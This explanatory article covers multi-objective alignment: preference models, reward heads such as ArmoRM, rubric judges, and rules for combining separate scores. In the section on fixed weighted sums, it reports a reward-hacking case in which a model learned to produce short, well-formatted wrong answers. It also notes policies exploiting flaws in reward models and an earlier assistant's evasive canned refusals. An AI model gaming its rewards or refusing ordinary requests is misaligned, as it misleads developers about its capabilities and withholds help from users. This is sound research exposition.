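# Separate rewards for separate principles: reward heads, gating networks and Pareto methods in AI alignment

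## From many principles to one training number

Multi-objective alignment is a branch of AI research in which a language model's answers get several separate scores, one for each standard an answer should meet. The usual training methods use one overall score. The standards, often called principles, include honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and they can conflict. A frank answer may upset the person who asked, and a helpful one may assist a crime. Any training method has to resolve such conflicts, but a single score doesn't show how they were resolved.

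### Training a policy from comparisons

Training from feedback starts with a model that can already write. Developers have trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers. The model is a policy, meaning that it gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Feedback training makes the answers people prefer more probable.

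The raw material is comparisons. A worker reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns from many thousands of such choices to give any answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. In the notation of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

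$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Fitting the preference model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. For InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI set it so that the sample answers its labelers wrote scored zero on average (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

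Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the preference model is only an approximation of what people like. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the failure: the policy exploits flaws in the scoring and can end up producing nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Training raises the quantity

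$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the preference model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the policy, computing each answer's log-probability under both models and subtracting the reference model's value from the policy's. An answer that is four times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this lowers the answer's reward by about 0.14 points.

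The reward $r$ is a scalar, so everything the raters cared about in an answer has to be combined into one number before the policy can learn from it.

### One preference model for sixteen principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic method of the same name that uses written principles. The researchers wrote 16 principles, all about harmlessness, and had a language model compare answers in place of human raters. For each comparison, they took a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, sampled two answers, and drew one of the 16 principles at random. They gave a feedback model the prompt, both answers and that principle as a multiple-choice question, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label. One of the principles combines four standards by asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be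 more likely to give.

This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on all of them, and ran reinforcement learning against it as before. No one stated how much weight harmlessness should have relative to helpfulness, or how much each of the 16 principles should have relative to the others.

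The mix of data is the closest thing to a weight. About 57 percent of the comparisons concern harmlessness, with an average of some 11,400 for each principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a reason not to read these shares as weights. They study cases where the standard behind a comparison influences the label but is not given to the preference model, such as when helpfulness and harmlessness labels are mixed. They prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the other answers. The ranking therefore depends on how often an answer wins, not on how much better it is.

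Suppose that 60 percent of the comparisons are about harmlessness and 40 percent about helpfulness, and that raters make no mistakes. One answer is slightly more harmless than its rival (0.51 against 0.50) but much less helpful (0.10 against 0.90). It wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the preference model ranks it higher. A weighted sum that uses the same proportions as weights, 0.6 and 0.4, gives it 0.35 and its rival 0.66, so it ranks the rival higher.

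Real systems will not follow this exactly, partly because the proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real raters are inconsistent on close pairs, and Bai and colleagues' probability labels preserve some of that inconsistency, so the size of a difference has some effect after all. Their harmlessness comparisons also came from hostile prompts and their helpfulness comparisons mostly from ordinary ones, so a preference model can presumably infer from the prompt which standard applied. Still, nobody can tell from the number of comparisons for each principle how much of one the model will trade for the other.

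An unstated trade-off between principles can surprise the people who set it. Anthropic's earlier assistant, which learned harmlessness from human raters, tended to answer sensitive questions with canned refusals. Bai and colleagues found that the raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, probably because their instructions asked only for the more harmless answer. A system with a single preference model can avoid this problem. The constitutional version was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than the earlier assistant at a given level of helpfulness, although they had now been told to prefer non-evasive answers, which lowered the earlier assistant's score. Its sixteen written principles are also far easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. But the list doesn't cover what happens when two principles conflict, or when one conflicts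 with helpfulness.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose someone with strep throat asks whether ginger tea will cure it. Answer A reads, in full, "No. See a doctor." Answer B is friendly, sympathetic and several sentences long, and it assures the person that the tea will clear the infection within days. A judge scores both answers from 0 to 1 on honesty and warmth. A gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for warmth, B gets the reverse, and both average 0.6.

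If the training algorithm receives only the 0.6, it reinforces the curt but true answer A and the warm but false answer B equally. A developer reading the logs sees two middling scores and cannot tell that A needs a kinder tone and B needs its facts corrected. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) criticize single-reward training in general for this problem, and add that a policy trained this way may learn to refuse everything, which maximizes harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Their method keeps the scores separate for inspection but still combines them into one number before each update.

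The vocabulary for such cases comes from optimization. The pair (0.9, 0.3) is a *reward vector*, a list of scores for one answer with one score per principle. A *combining rule*, which the technical literature calls a scalarization function, is any function that turns the vector into a single number. The most common is the weighted sum. Its *weights* are non-negative numbers that add up to one, and each says how much one point on its principle contributes to the total. With two more answers to the question about the tea, the scores look like this:

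| Answer | Honesty | Warmth | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true and curt | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B: false and warm | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C: hedged and fairly kind | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D: vague and cold | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Shifting weight towards honesty breaks the tie in A's favor. A beats D on both principles, so no weights are needed to reject D. One option Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every principle and strictly higher on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available option dominates it, which is true here of A, B and C. The *Pareto front* is the set of their score vectors. Moving from one point on the front to another raises the score on one principle and lowers it on the other, so choosing between A, B and C requires a judgment about how much warmth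 to give up for more honesty. Weights are one way to express that judgment, but they can never select C, even though it is Pareto-optimal, because under every possible pair of weights either A or B scores at least 0.60 and beats it.

In training, the same definitions apply to whole policies. A policy's vector is the average of its answers' vectors, and one policy dominates another if its average is at least as high for every principle and higher for at least one.

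### Where the multi-objective view comes from

These ideas entered reinforcement learning well before chat assistants existed, and they met resistance. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, had proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single scalar signal. The hypothesis allows that people want several things, but it implies that someone can always convert those wants into one reward beforehand. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) responded by describing three cases in which that conversion is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

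In the *unknown weights* case, the weights become known too late to compute a policy for them. Their example is a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution. The price of pollution credits changes daily, and the planners cannot recompute a complex timetable each time. They should instead prepare a set of policies that includes a best one for any price, then choose from the set once they know the price.

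*Decision support* covers situations in which nobody can state the weights. For example, a new train line would make the transport system faster but spoil a beautiful view, and the members of the committee deciding on it disagree. Roijers and colleagues concede that the view could be priced, say from the fall in nearby house prices, but they argue that setting weights means judging trade-offs in the abstract, and that people often find it far easier to choose among real options. The algorithm therefore discards the policies that would not be best under any weights, and the committee considers the rest.

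The *known weights* case is the one in which separation has least to offer. If the combining rule is a weighted sum, the weighted sum of average scores equals the average of the weighted sums:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}]$$

A developer can therefore combine the rewards into a weighted sum in advance and train on the resulting scalar with standard methods. The equation fails only when the rule for combining rewards is not a weighted sum. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, accepts that for language models too, a weighted sum of separate rewards has no advantage in theory over a single reward, although in practice the separate rewards may be easier to specify than a single one.

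Later work put more stress on who makes the decision. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design process as partly blind. An engineer guesses a reward, trains the system, looks at its behavior and adjusts the guess until the result seems acceptable. Doubling the weight on power output does not double the power, so the engineer has to guess at consequences as well as other people's preferences. Technical staff end up making a choice that may belong to a government. A single reward also makes behavior harder to explain. If a robot smashes a vase, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. With separate values, the owner could learn that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point, and could then dispute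 either the estimate or the priority. As a small piece of evidence from engineering, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of controllers for a wet clutch. One trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results, and a later one compared several combining rules on the same task and found better controllers.

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) applied the multi-objective argument to ethics in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They looked at ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI and found that each requires a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. On this view, aligning AI with human values has the same structure as the transport problem. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) used the argument to dispute a claim by Sutton and three co-authors that reward maximization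 is enough to account for intelligence. Vamplew (2024) extended it to stakeholders with conflicting values in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Much of this literature comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers; Vamplew, Roijers and Dazeley all worked on both the survey and the practical guide. Their arguments establish that alignment involves several principles, but whether a trained model behaves differently when developers keep those principles separate is an empirical question.

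Roijers and colleagues assume that before any policy goes into use, someone reduces its vector to a single judgment of value, even if only in a user's head. If so, separating the rewards for honesty and warmth cannot remove the trade-off between them, but it can postpone the trade-off or hand it to someone else. ArmoRM, a reward model with a small network that sets the weights from each prompt, leaves it to a learned component. The method in *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages finished models, so the choice can wait until after training. The question about all such mechanisms is whether they change which trade-offs a model makes, or only when the weights are chosen and by whom. Changing when the choice is made can also change the trade-off, because a committee that sees finished alternatives may settle on one that its members would never have reached by agreeing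 on weights in advance.

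## How a separate score for each principle is learned

Every method that postpones the choice of weights, or leaves it to someone else, needs a reward vector, which holds a separate score for each principle. Developers can collect ratings for each attribute and train a small output layer to predict them. They can also have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria, give a reward model the principle as text, or train a whole preference model for each principle. Each approach produces scores with different labels, but showing that the scores measure different things is harder.

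### Ratings for each attribute

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that Nvidia built for this purpose. Nvidia collected four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, and some 200 people rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: correctness (all the pertinent facts and no errors), coherence (clarity and consistency), complexity (the expertise needed to write the answer), verbosity (the amount of detail) and overall helpfulness. After filtering, 37,120 rated answers remained. Because people rated each answer on its own, doubling the number of answers per prompt would only double the work, whereas it would take about four times as much work if people compared every pair of answers.

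In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 63,967 instructions, drawing four models at random from a pool of 17 for each instruction. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the ratings consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of every grade, asked for a rationale and showed it the four answers together. In this dataset, honesty means only that a model knows what it doesn't know and expresses uncertainty, while truthfulness covers agreement with the facts. A model trained on these labels learns to score answers by those definitions, even if its users understand the words differently.

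The HelpSteer team distrusted ratings by GPT-4 because its biases as a rater were unclear and people often had not checked its work. But human raters disagree too. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. In the first round, kappa was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team clarified its guidelines, used up to five raters per answer, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and removed about a tenth of the samples because raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. The improvement comes partly from better instructions and partly from discarding ratings that disagreed, since about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. Discarding them is reasonable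 when the disagreement is about factual errors, but it can remove the minority view when people hold different values.

### What a pairwise label discards

Ordinary preference models need pairs of answers, so developers often convert ratings into comparisons. The resulting labels record which answer was rated higher, but not by how much. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ArmoRM, points out that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 therefore gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

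When HelpSteer2 turned its training data into pairs, it used only the helpfulness rating and dropped every pair in which the two answers scored the same. This left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs. The other four ratings had no influence on any label, so the model could learn nothing from two answers that were equally helpful but differed in coherence.

Conversion also discards the level of the scores. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores can differ from one prompt to the next, since adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the fit unchanged:

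$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2* that an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer that scores 2 on another. But if a model predicts ratings directly, a 2 for coherence should mean the same on every prompt, so a person can use its scores to describe answers as well as rank them.

### Reward heads

ArmoRM predicts ratings with a set of *reward heads*, one for each attribute. Wang and colleagues began with an existing preference model of the ordinary kind, built on Llama 3 8B. They removed its output layer and ran each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ through what remained. The activity of the last layer at the final token is a long list of numbers, the features $f(x,y)$. A new linear layer $W$ has one column of coefficients per attribute, and multiplying a column by the features gives that attribute's score. ArmoRM has 19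 columns, which the team fitted to ratings from eight datasets by minimizing the squared error:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^{\top} f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|_2^2 \;=\; \min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{19} \mathbb{E}\big[(w_i^{\top} f(x,y) - r_i)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of ratings for the answer. If the raters gave 4 for correctness and the head predicts 3.2, that head contributes 0.64 to the error. The researchers kept the language model frozen, so they could compute the features once and then fit the heads by regression on a CPU.

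The right-hand side of the equation is a sum with one term per attribute, and with a frozen model no term affects another. Fitting 19 heads together gives the same result as 19 separate regressions. The heads still have their features in common, and this limits how far apart they can be. Suppose that the same answers have ratings for honesty, $r_1$, and helpfulness, $r_2$. The least-squares solution for each head is $w_i = \mathbb{E}[ff^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[f r_i]$, and subtracting one from the other gives

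$$w_1 - w_2 = \mathbb{E}[ff^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(r_1 - r_2)\big]$$

Two heads can differ only if their ratings differ and the features predict the difference. If raters almost always give an answer the same number for honesty and helpfulness, the honesty and helpfulness heads will be nearly identical.

Other designs train the language model along with the heads. HelpSteer2 did this with a Llama 3 70B model and five heads, then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The model scored the better answer higher 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer dataset. The HelpSteer2 dataset had more raters per answer and better answers to rate, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. RewardBench also doesn't test the heads separately, because it grades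 a single choice between two answers.

A head's score can also look more precise than it is. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, trained heads that assign an answer to one of several levels of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Their 72-billion-parameter model chose the right level 96 percent of the time when the levels were coarsest and 38 percent of the time when they were finest.

### Judges with a list of criteria

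For the rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026, a developer writes a list of criteria, and a language model judge scores each answer on each criterion. This requires neither rated data nor a new output layer. For the question about ginger tea and strep throat, the criteria might be that the answer denies that tea cures the infection, recommends a doctor, and has a kind tone. The scores form the reward vector. Dineen and colleagues' QA-LIGN also gets its separate scores from a judge.

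*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a judge of this kind for general attributes, including those of HelpSteer2. The judge's prompt contains the definition of an attribute and all the candidate answers, and the researchers sample its scores several times to make them more reliable. They can change a standard by editing the prompt, whereas a reward head would need new ratings.

Language-model judges differ in severity much more than their correlation with human marks suggests. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese school essays on five official criteria. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points. A constant difference in severity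 cancels out if training only compares answers that the same judge marked, but it matters if the developer has set a fixed pass mark for harmlessness or changes judges during training.

### A principle as input text

RewardAnything (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a language model trained specifically for this kind of judging. Given a principle in plain English, a prompt and a group of candidate answers, it writes out its reasoning, scores each answer by how well it follows the principle, and ranks them all. A developer can obtain a reward vector by running the model once for each principle.

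The team wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a text, and trained the model by reinforcement learning. Most of its reward depends on how closely its scores and ranking match a reference judgment. The penalty for putting two answers in the wrong order grows with the gap between their reference scores, which a pairwise label would not record. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, the model loses more reward for swapping the first two answers than for swapping the last two.

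For their benchmark, RABench, Yu and colleagues took 50 of the principles and had ten models write answers. Four other language models scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the orderings that enough of them supported. Two people then checked each ranking, agreeing with each other 89 percent of the time, and the team kept only the rankings both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The benchmark therefore tests agreement with AI consensus rankings that people screened, which is weaker evidence than agreement with rankings that people produced themselves.

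A principle can also contain a trade-off. One of the team's examples of tone is balancing honesty and encouragement. The model returns one score for this principle, so it weighs honesty against encouragement internally, much as an ordinary preference model does. Scoring the two separately requires a principle for each, and the same network still produces both scores.

### Correlated ratings

In psychology, a *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression of something affects their ratings of its particular qualities. For example, a reader who likes an answer's friendly tone may rate its accuracy too highly. The ratings are then more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves. Some correlation is legitimate, because a wrong answer is usually less helpful.

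The two HelpSteer datasets show how strong the correlations can be. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that an attribute rises and falls exactly in step with helpfulness, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement (kappa), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
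| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In the first dataset, correctness alone accounts for 72.7 percent of the variation in helpfulness, a figure obtained by squaring the correlation between them. Wang and colleagues report that all four other attributes together account for 73.0 percent, and present this as evidence that the attributes explain what makes an answer helpful. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add almost nothing once correctness is known. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89 percent, and the gap between an answer's correctness and helpfulness ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points. By the subtraction above, two heads could learn to distinguish correctness from helpfulness only from this gap, part of which is noise from the raters.

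The HelpSteer2 team's explanation is that nearly all the answers in the newer dataset were coherent, so factual accuracy decided which ones were helpful. The choice of answers probably helps make scores correlate in other datasets too. UltraFeedback's answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker ones, and weaker models tend to be both less truthful and less helpful. Answers that are true but unhelpful, or pleasant but false, are presumably rarer, but they are the cases where developers most need separate scores.

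To separate halo from real correlation, Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty, then correlated what was left over. The judges' raw marks for different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, while the leftover correlation averaged 0.26. When six cheaper judges marked each criterion in a separate call, their median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A developer who uses a rubric can do the same, though it takes more calls. The drop was an exploratory result and came from school essays, not assistants' answers. Language models may be no worse than people in this respect. On two sets of English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters, but Sunkavalli treats that comparison as unresolved because the figures changed a lot with the statistical setup.

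Length is another source of correlation. The ArmoRM team found that most of the model's 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtract a correction before a gating network sets the weights. Verbosity and helpfulness are barely correlated in HelpSteer2's human ratings, so ArmoRM's correlation may come from its other training data or from features its heads share.

### Training an overall score alongside the attribute scores

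Shared features can also be useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put an ordinary preference head and a set of attribute heads on one language model and trained everything together. Zhang and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The quantity that training lowers has one term for each kind of data:

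$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r))\big)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_M^{\top} f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry fit, where $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The second term is the squared error on the ratings. The two terms can use different prompts and answers, so a developer can combine a large set of cheap comparisons with a small set of expensive ratings.

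Both kinds of head improved. When the team trained Mistral 7B on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, against 66.0 when it trained those heads on ratings alone. In a test with the smaller Gemma 2B, the preference head's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0. A version with a gating network scored 89.0, just above the 88.8 of the HelpSteer2 team's 70-billion-parameter model, though the gated version had the extra comparisons to learn from. The attribute heads' gains were uneven. In four setups, the change in their accuracy in the benchmark's hard chat category ranged from a 4.1-point drop to a 1.7-point gain. The HelpSteer2 team considers that category the best test of whether a model can tell good answers from excellent ones.

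The paper mainly studies policies that exploit flaws in a reward model. In its test, Gemma 2B wrote up to 405 answers per prompt, and the answer the reward model scored highest was checked with a larger model that stood in for real preferences. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. Answers picked by the jointly trained scores kept improving as the number of candidates grew. Averaging two separately trained reward models, one for overall preference and one for attributes, did worse in this test than an ordinary preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

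Zhang and colleagues found that the jointly trained preference head worked about as well without the attribute scores as with them. They explain this with a theorem. If overall preference and the attribute ratings are positively correlated, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{M,i}^{\top} f(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, w_S^{\top} f(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

A high overall score thus guarantees a minimum for the average of the $K$ attribute scores. This guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, because the proof assumes bounded features, for which some $\varepsilon$ makes the inequality true for any $c$. The guarantee also covers only the average, which is the same for an answer that scores 4 for correctness and 0 for coherence as for one that scores 2 for each. The result supports collecting separate ratings even for a developer who wants a single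 reward, but it depends on the attributes agreeing with overall preference. It doesn't show that the heads can tell conflicting attributes apart.

### Separate models learned from comparisons

The remaining option is to train a completely separate model for each score. Williams's MORLAIF trains a preference model for each principle on comparisons made by a language model. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to simulated machines, such as a lunar lander and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Each of several teachers compares short stretches of behavior, and the system fits a reward model to each teacher's choices, with no parameters shared between the models. It then trains a set of policies on different weightings of the learned rewards.

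Each of these rewards represents a teacher rather than a single principle. A teacher who cares about a robot's speed, jump height and energy use combines all three before choosing, so the teacher's reward already contains a trade-off. Adikari and colleagues show why that trade-off is hard to undo. With $d$ underlying qualities, a comparison made under one fixed set of weights provides information about only one combination of them and leaves the other $d-1$ directions undetermined. LEMUR therefore asks each teacher to judge under slightly different weights each time. A simulated teacher can do this on request, but a human rater would find it difficult to value energy use a few percent more from one comparison to the next.

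In all four simulated environments, LEMUR came closer than competing methods to the results of a system that had access to the true rewards. Some of those methods merged the teachers' feedback into one reward, so keeping the rewards separate did change the trained behavior in these tasks. For language models the approach takes more computation, because several networks have to process every answer. It also doesn't remove halo from the data. If a rater's liking for a warm answer influences both the honesty and the warmth comparisons, two separate models will learn the same bias.

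## Rules that combine the scores

The usual reinforcement learning algorithms accept one number per answer, so a developer with a reward vector needs a rule for combining the scores. This rule determines which answers training reinforces. The most common rule, a weighted sum with fixed weights, makes the least use of the separate scores.

### A fixed weighted sum is one reward

In the known-weights case, a developer can combine the rewards in advance and train on the total. With fixed weights, that total depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a single reward model could learn it and would train the same policy. With linear reward heads like ArmoRM's, that single model takes one line to write down:

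$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(W^{\top} f(x,y)\big) = (W\mathbf{w})^{\top} f(x,y)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $W\mathbf{w}$ is one column of coefficients, so nineteen heads with fixed weights amount to one head.

Scoring principles separately can still help when the scores are combined in a fixed sum, because it can make the scores more accurate or the weights easier to change. There is some evidence that it improves accuracy. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on harmlessness, but only 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. Separate scores also let a developer change a weight without collecting new ratings, though the policy then has to be trained again.

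A policy can also raise the sum by sacrificing one score for the others, even when every score is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three available points. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9 percent before training to 37.5 percent afterwards. When correctness had twice the weight of each other reward, accuracy after training was 45.9 percent, still below the accuracy before training.

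Each of the three rewards was sound on its own, but format and length were easier to learn, and a model could earn those rewards even when its answer was wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reward for AI agents, which added a bonus for grounding and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. The sum improved behavior compared with rewarding correctness alone, but it described a good agent "without requiring one". To make correctness a requirement, a developer needs a rule under which the value of one score depends on the others.

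### Rules that fixed weights cannot reproduce

Suppose a judge scores two answers from −1 to 1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in that order. Answer P, a clear and accurate set of instructions for something dangerous, gets (0.9, 0.9, −0.5). Answer Q, a safe but vague reply, gets (0.2, 0.3, 0.6).

| Rule | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.30 |
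| Minimum | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Cube root of the product, scores first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Veto: −1 if harmlessness is negative, otherwise the mean | −1.00 | 0.37 |

The mean and the median rank P higher, and every other rule ranks Q higher. A weighted sum could also rank Q higher if harmlessness had enough weight, but that weight would apply to every other pair of answers, including pairs in which both are safe.

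The *minimum* counts only the lowest score. In the earlier example of ginger tea and strep throat, it selects answer C, the hedged and fairly kind one that no weights could select. Its drawback is that it gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest score. The *soft minimum* is a weighted average in which low scores get more weight:

$$\sum_i \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

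A *soft minimum* behaves like the minimum at a temperature $T$ close to zero, and like the mean at a very high temperature. A *lower quantile* takes a score near the bottom of the list. With twelve scores and a quantile of one third, this is roughly the fourth lowest, so three principles can fail badly without affecting the combined score. The *median* depends only on the middle one or two scores, so it is robust against one faulty preference model but also insensitive to one serious violation.

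The *product* rewards proportional gains, so raising one score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling every honesty score multiplies all the totals by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The product requires positive scores, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. A *lexicographic* rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the standard strategies, ranks the principles and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the top principle would decide nearly every comparison.

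Subtracting the variance comes from work that trains several reward models on the same objective and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from one formula for caution about an uncertain reward, under different assumptions about the uncertainty and how pessimistic to be. When the models score different principles, a gap between their scores may accurately describe the answer, and the penalty can lower the total for a better answer. Under the table's rule, scores of (0.75, 0, 0) give a total of 0.125 and scores of (1, 0, 0) give 0.111, although the second answer Pareto-dominates the first.

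Most of these rules also require more of the scores than a sum does. Scores trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point, so they would fit the comparisons equally well with a constant added to every honesty score for one prompt. This raises all the weighted sums for that prompt equally, so their ranking stays the same, but it can change which score is the minimum or whether a score falls below a veto line. A developer using such a rule needs scores whose absolute values are meaningful, such as predicted ratings or a judge's grades.

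Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that most multi-objective tasks cannot be expressed as a single standard reward, which depends only on the current state and action. This matters less for a language model that gets its reward at the end of an answer. By then the state includes the whole text, so even a rule such as a minimum or a veto depends only on the prompt and the answer, and one sufficiently flexible reward model could in principle learn it. Separate scores make such a rule easy to write down and inspect.

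### MORLAIF's test of seven rules

Williams compared seven rules in MORLAIF: the weighted sum, minimum, soft minimum, variance penalty, lower quantile, median and product. A language model with basic instruction training wrote pairs of answers to prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each principle, Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo pick the better answer by that principle alone, then trained a separate preference model on those choices. The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Most of the preference models were small sets of parameters added to a shared base model, which kept their memory use low.

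One baseline followed the Constitutional AI procedure, with a single preference model and a randomly drawn principle for each comparison. The other combined 12 preference models, each trained the same way, to check whether an advantage could come from having many models rather than many principles.

The combined scores predicted which answer people preferred in held-out comparisons better than the single preference model did, whichever rule combined them. The combined models built on GPT-2-medium were slightly more accurate than a single preference model built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

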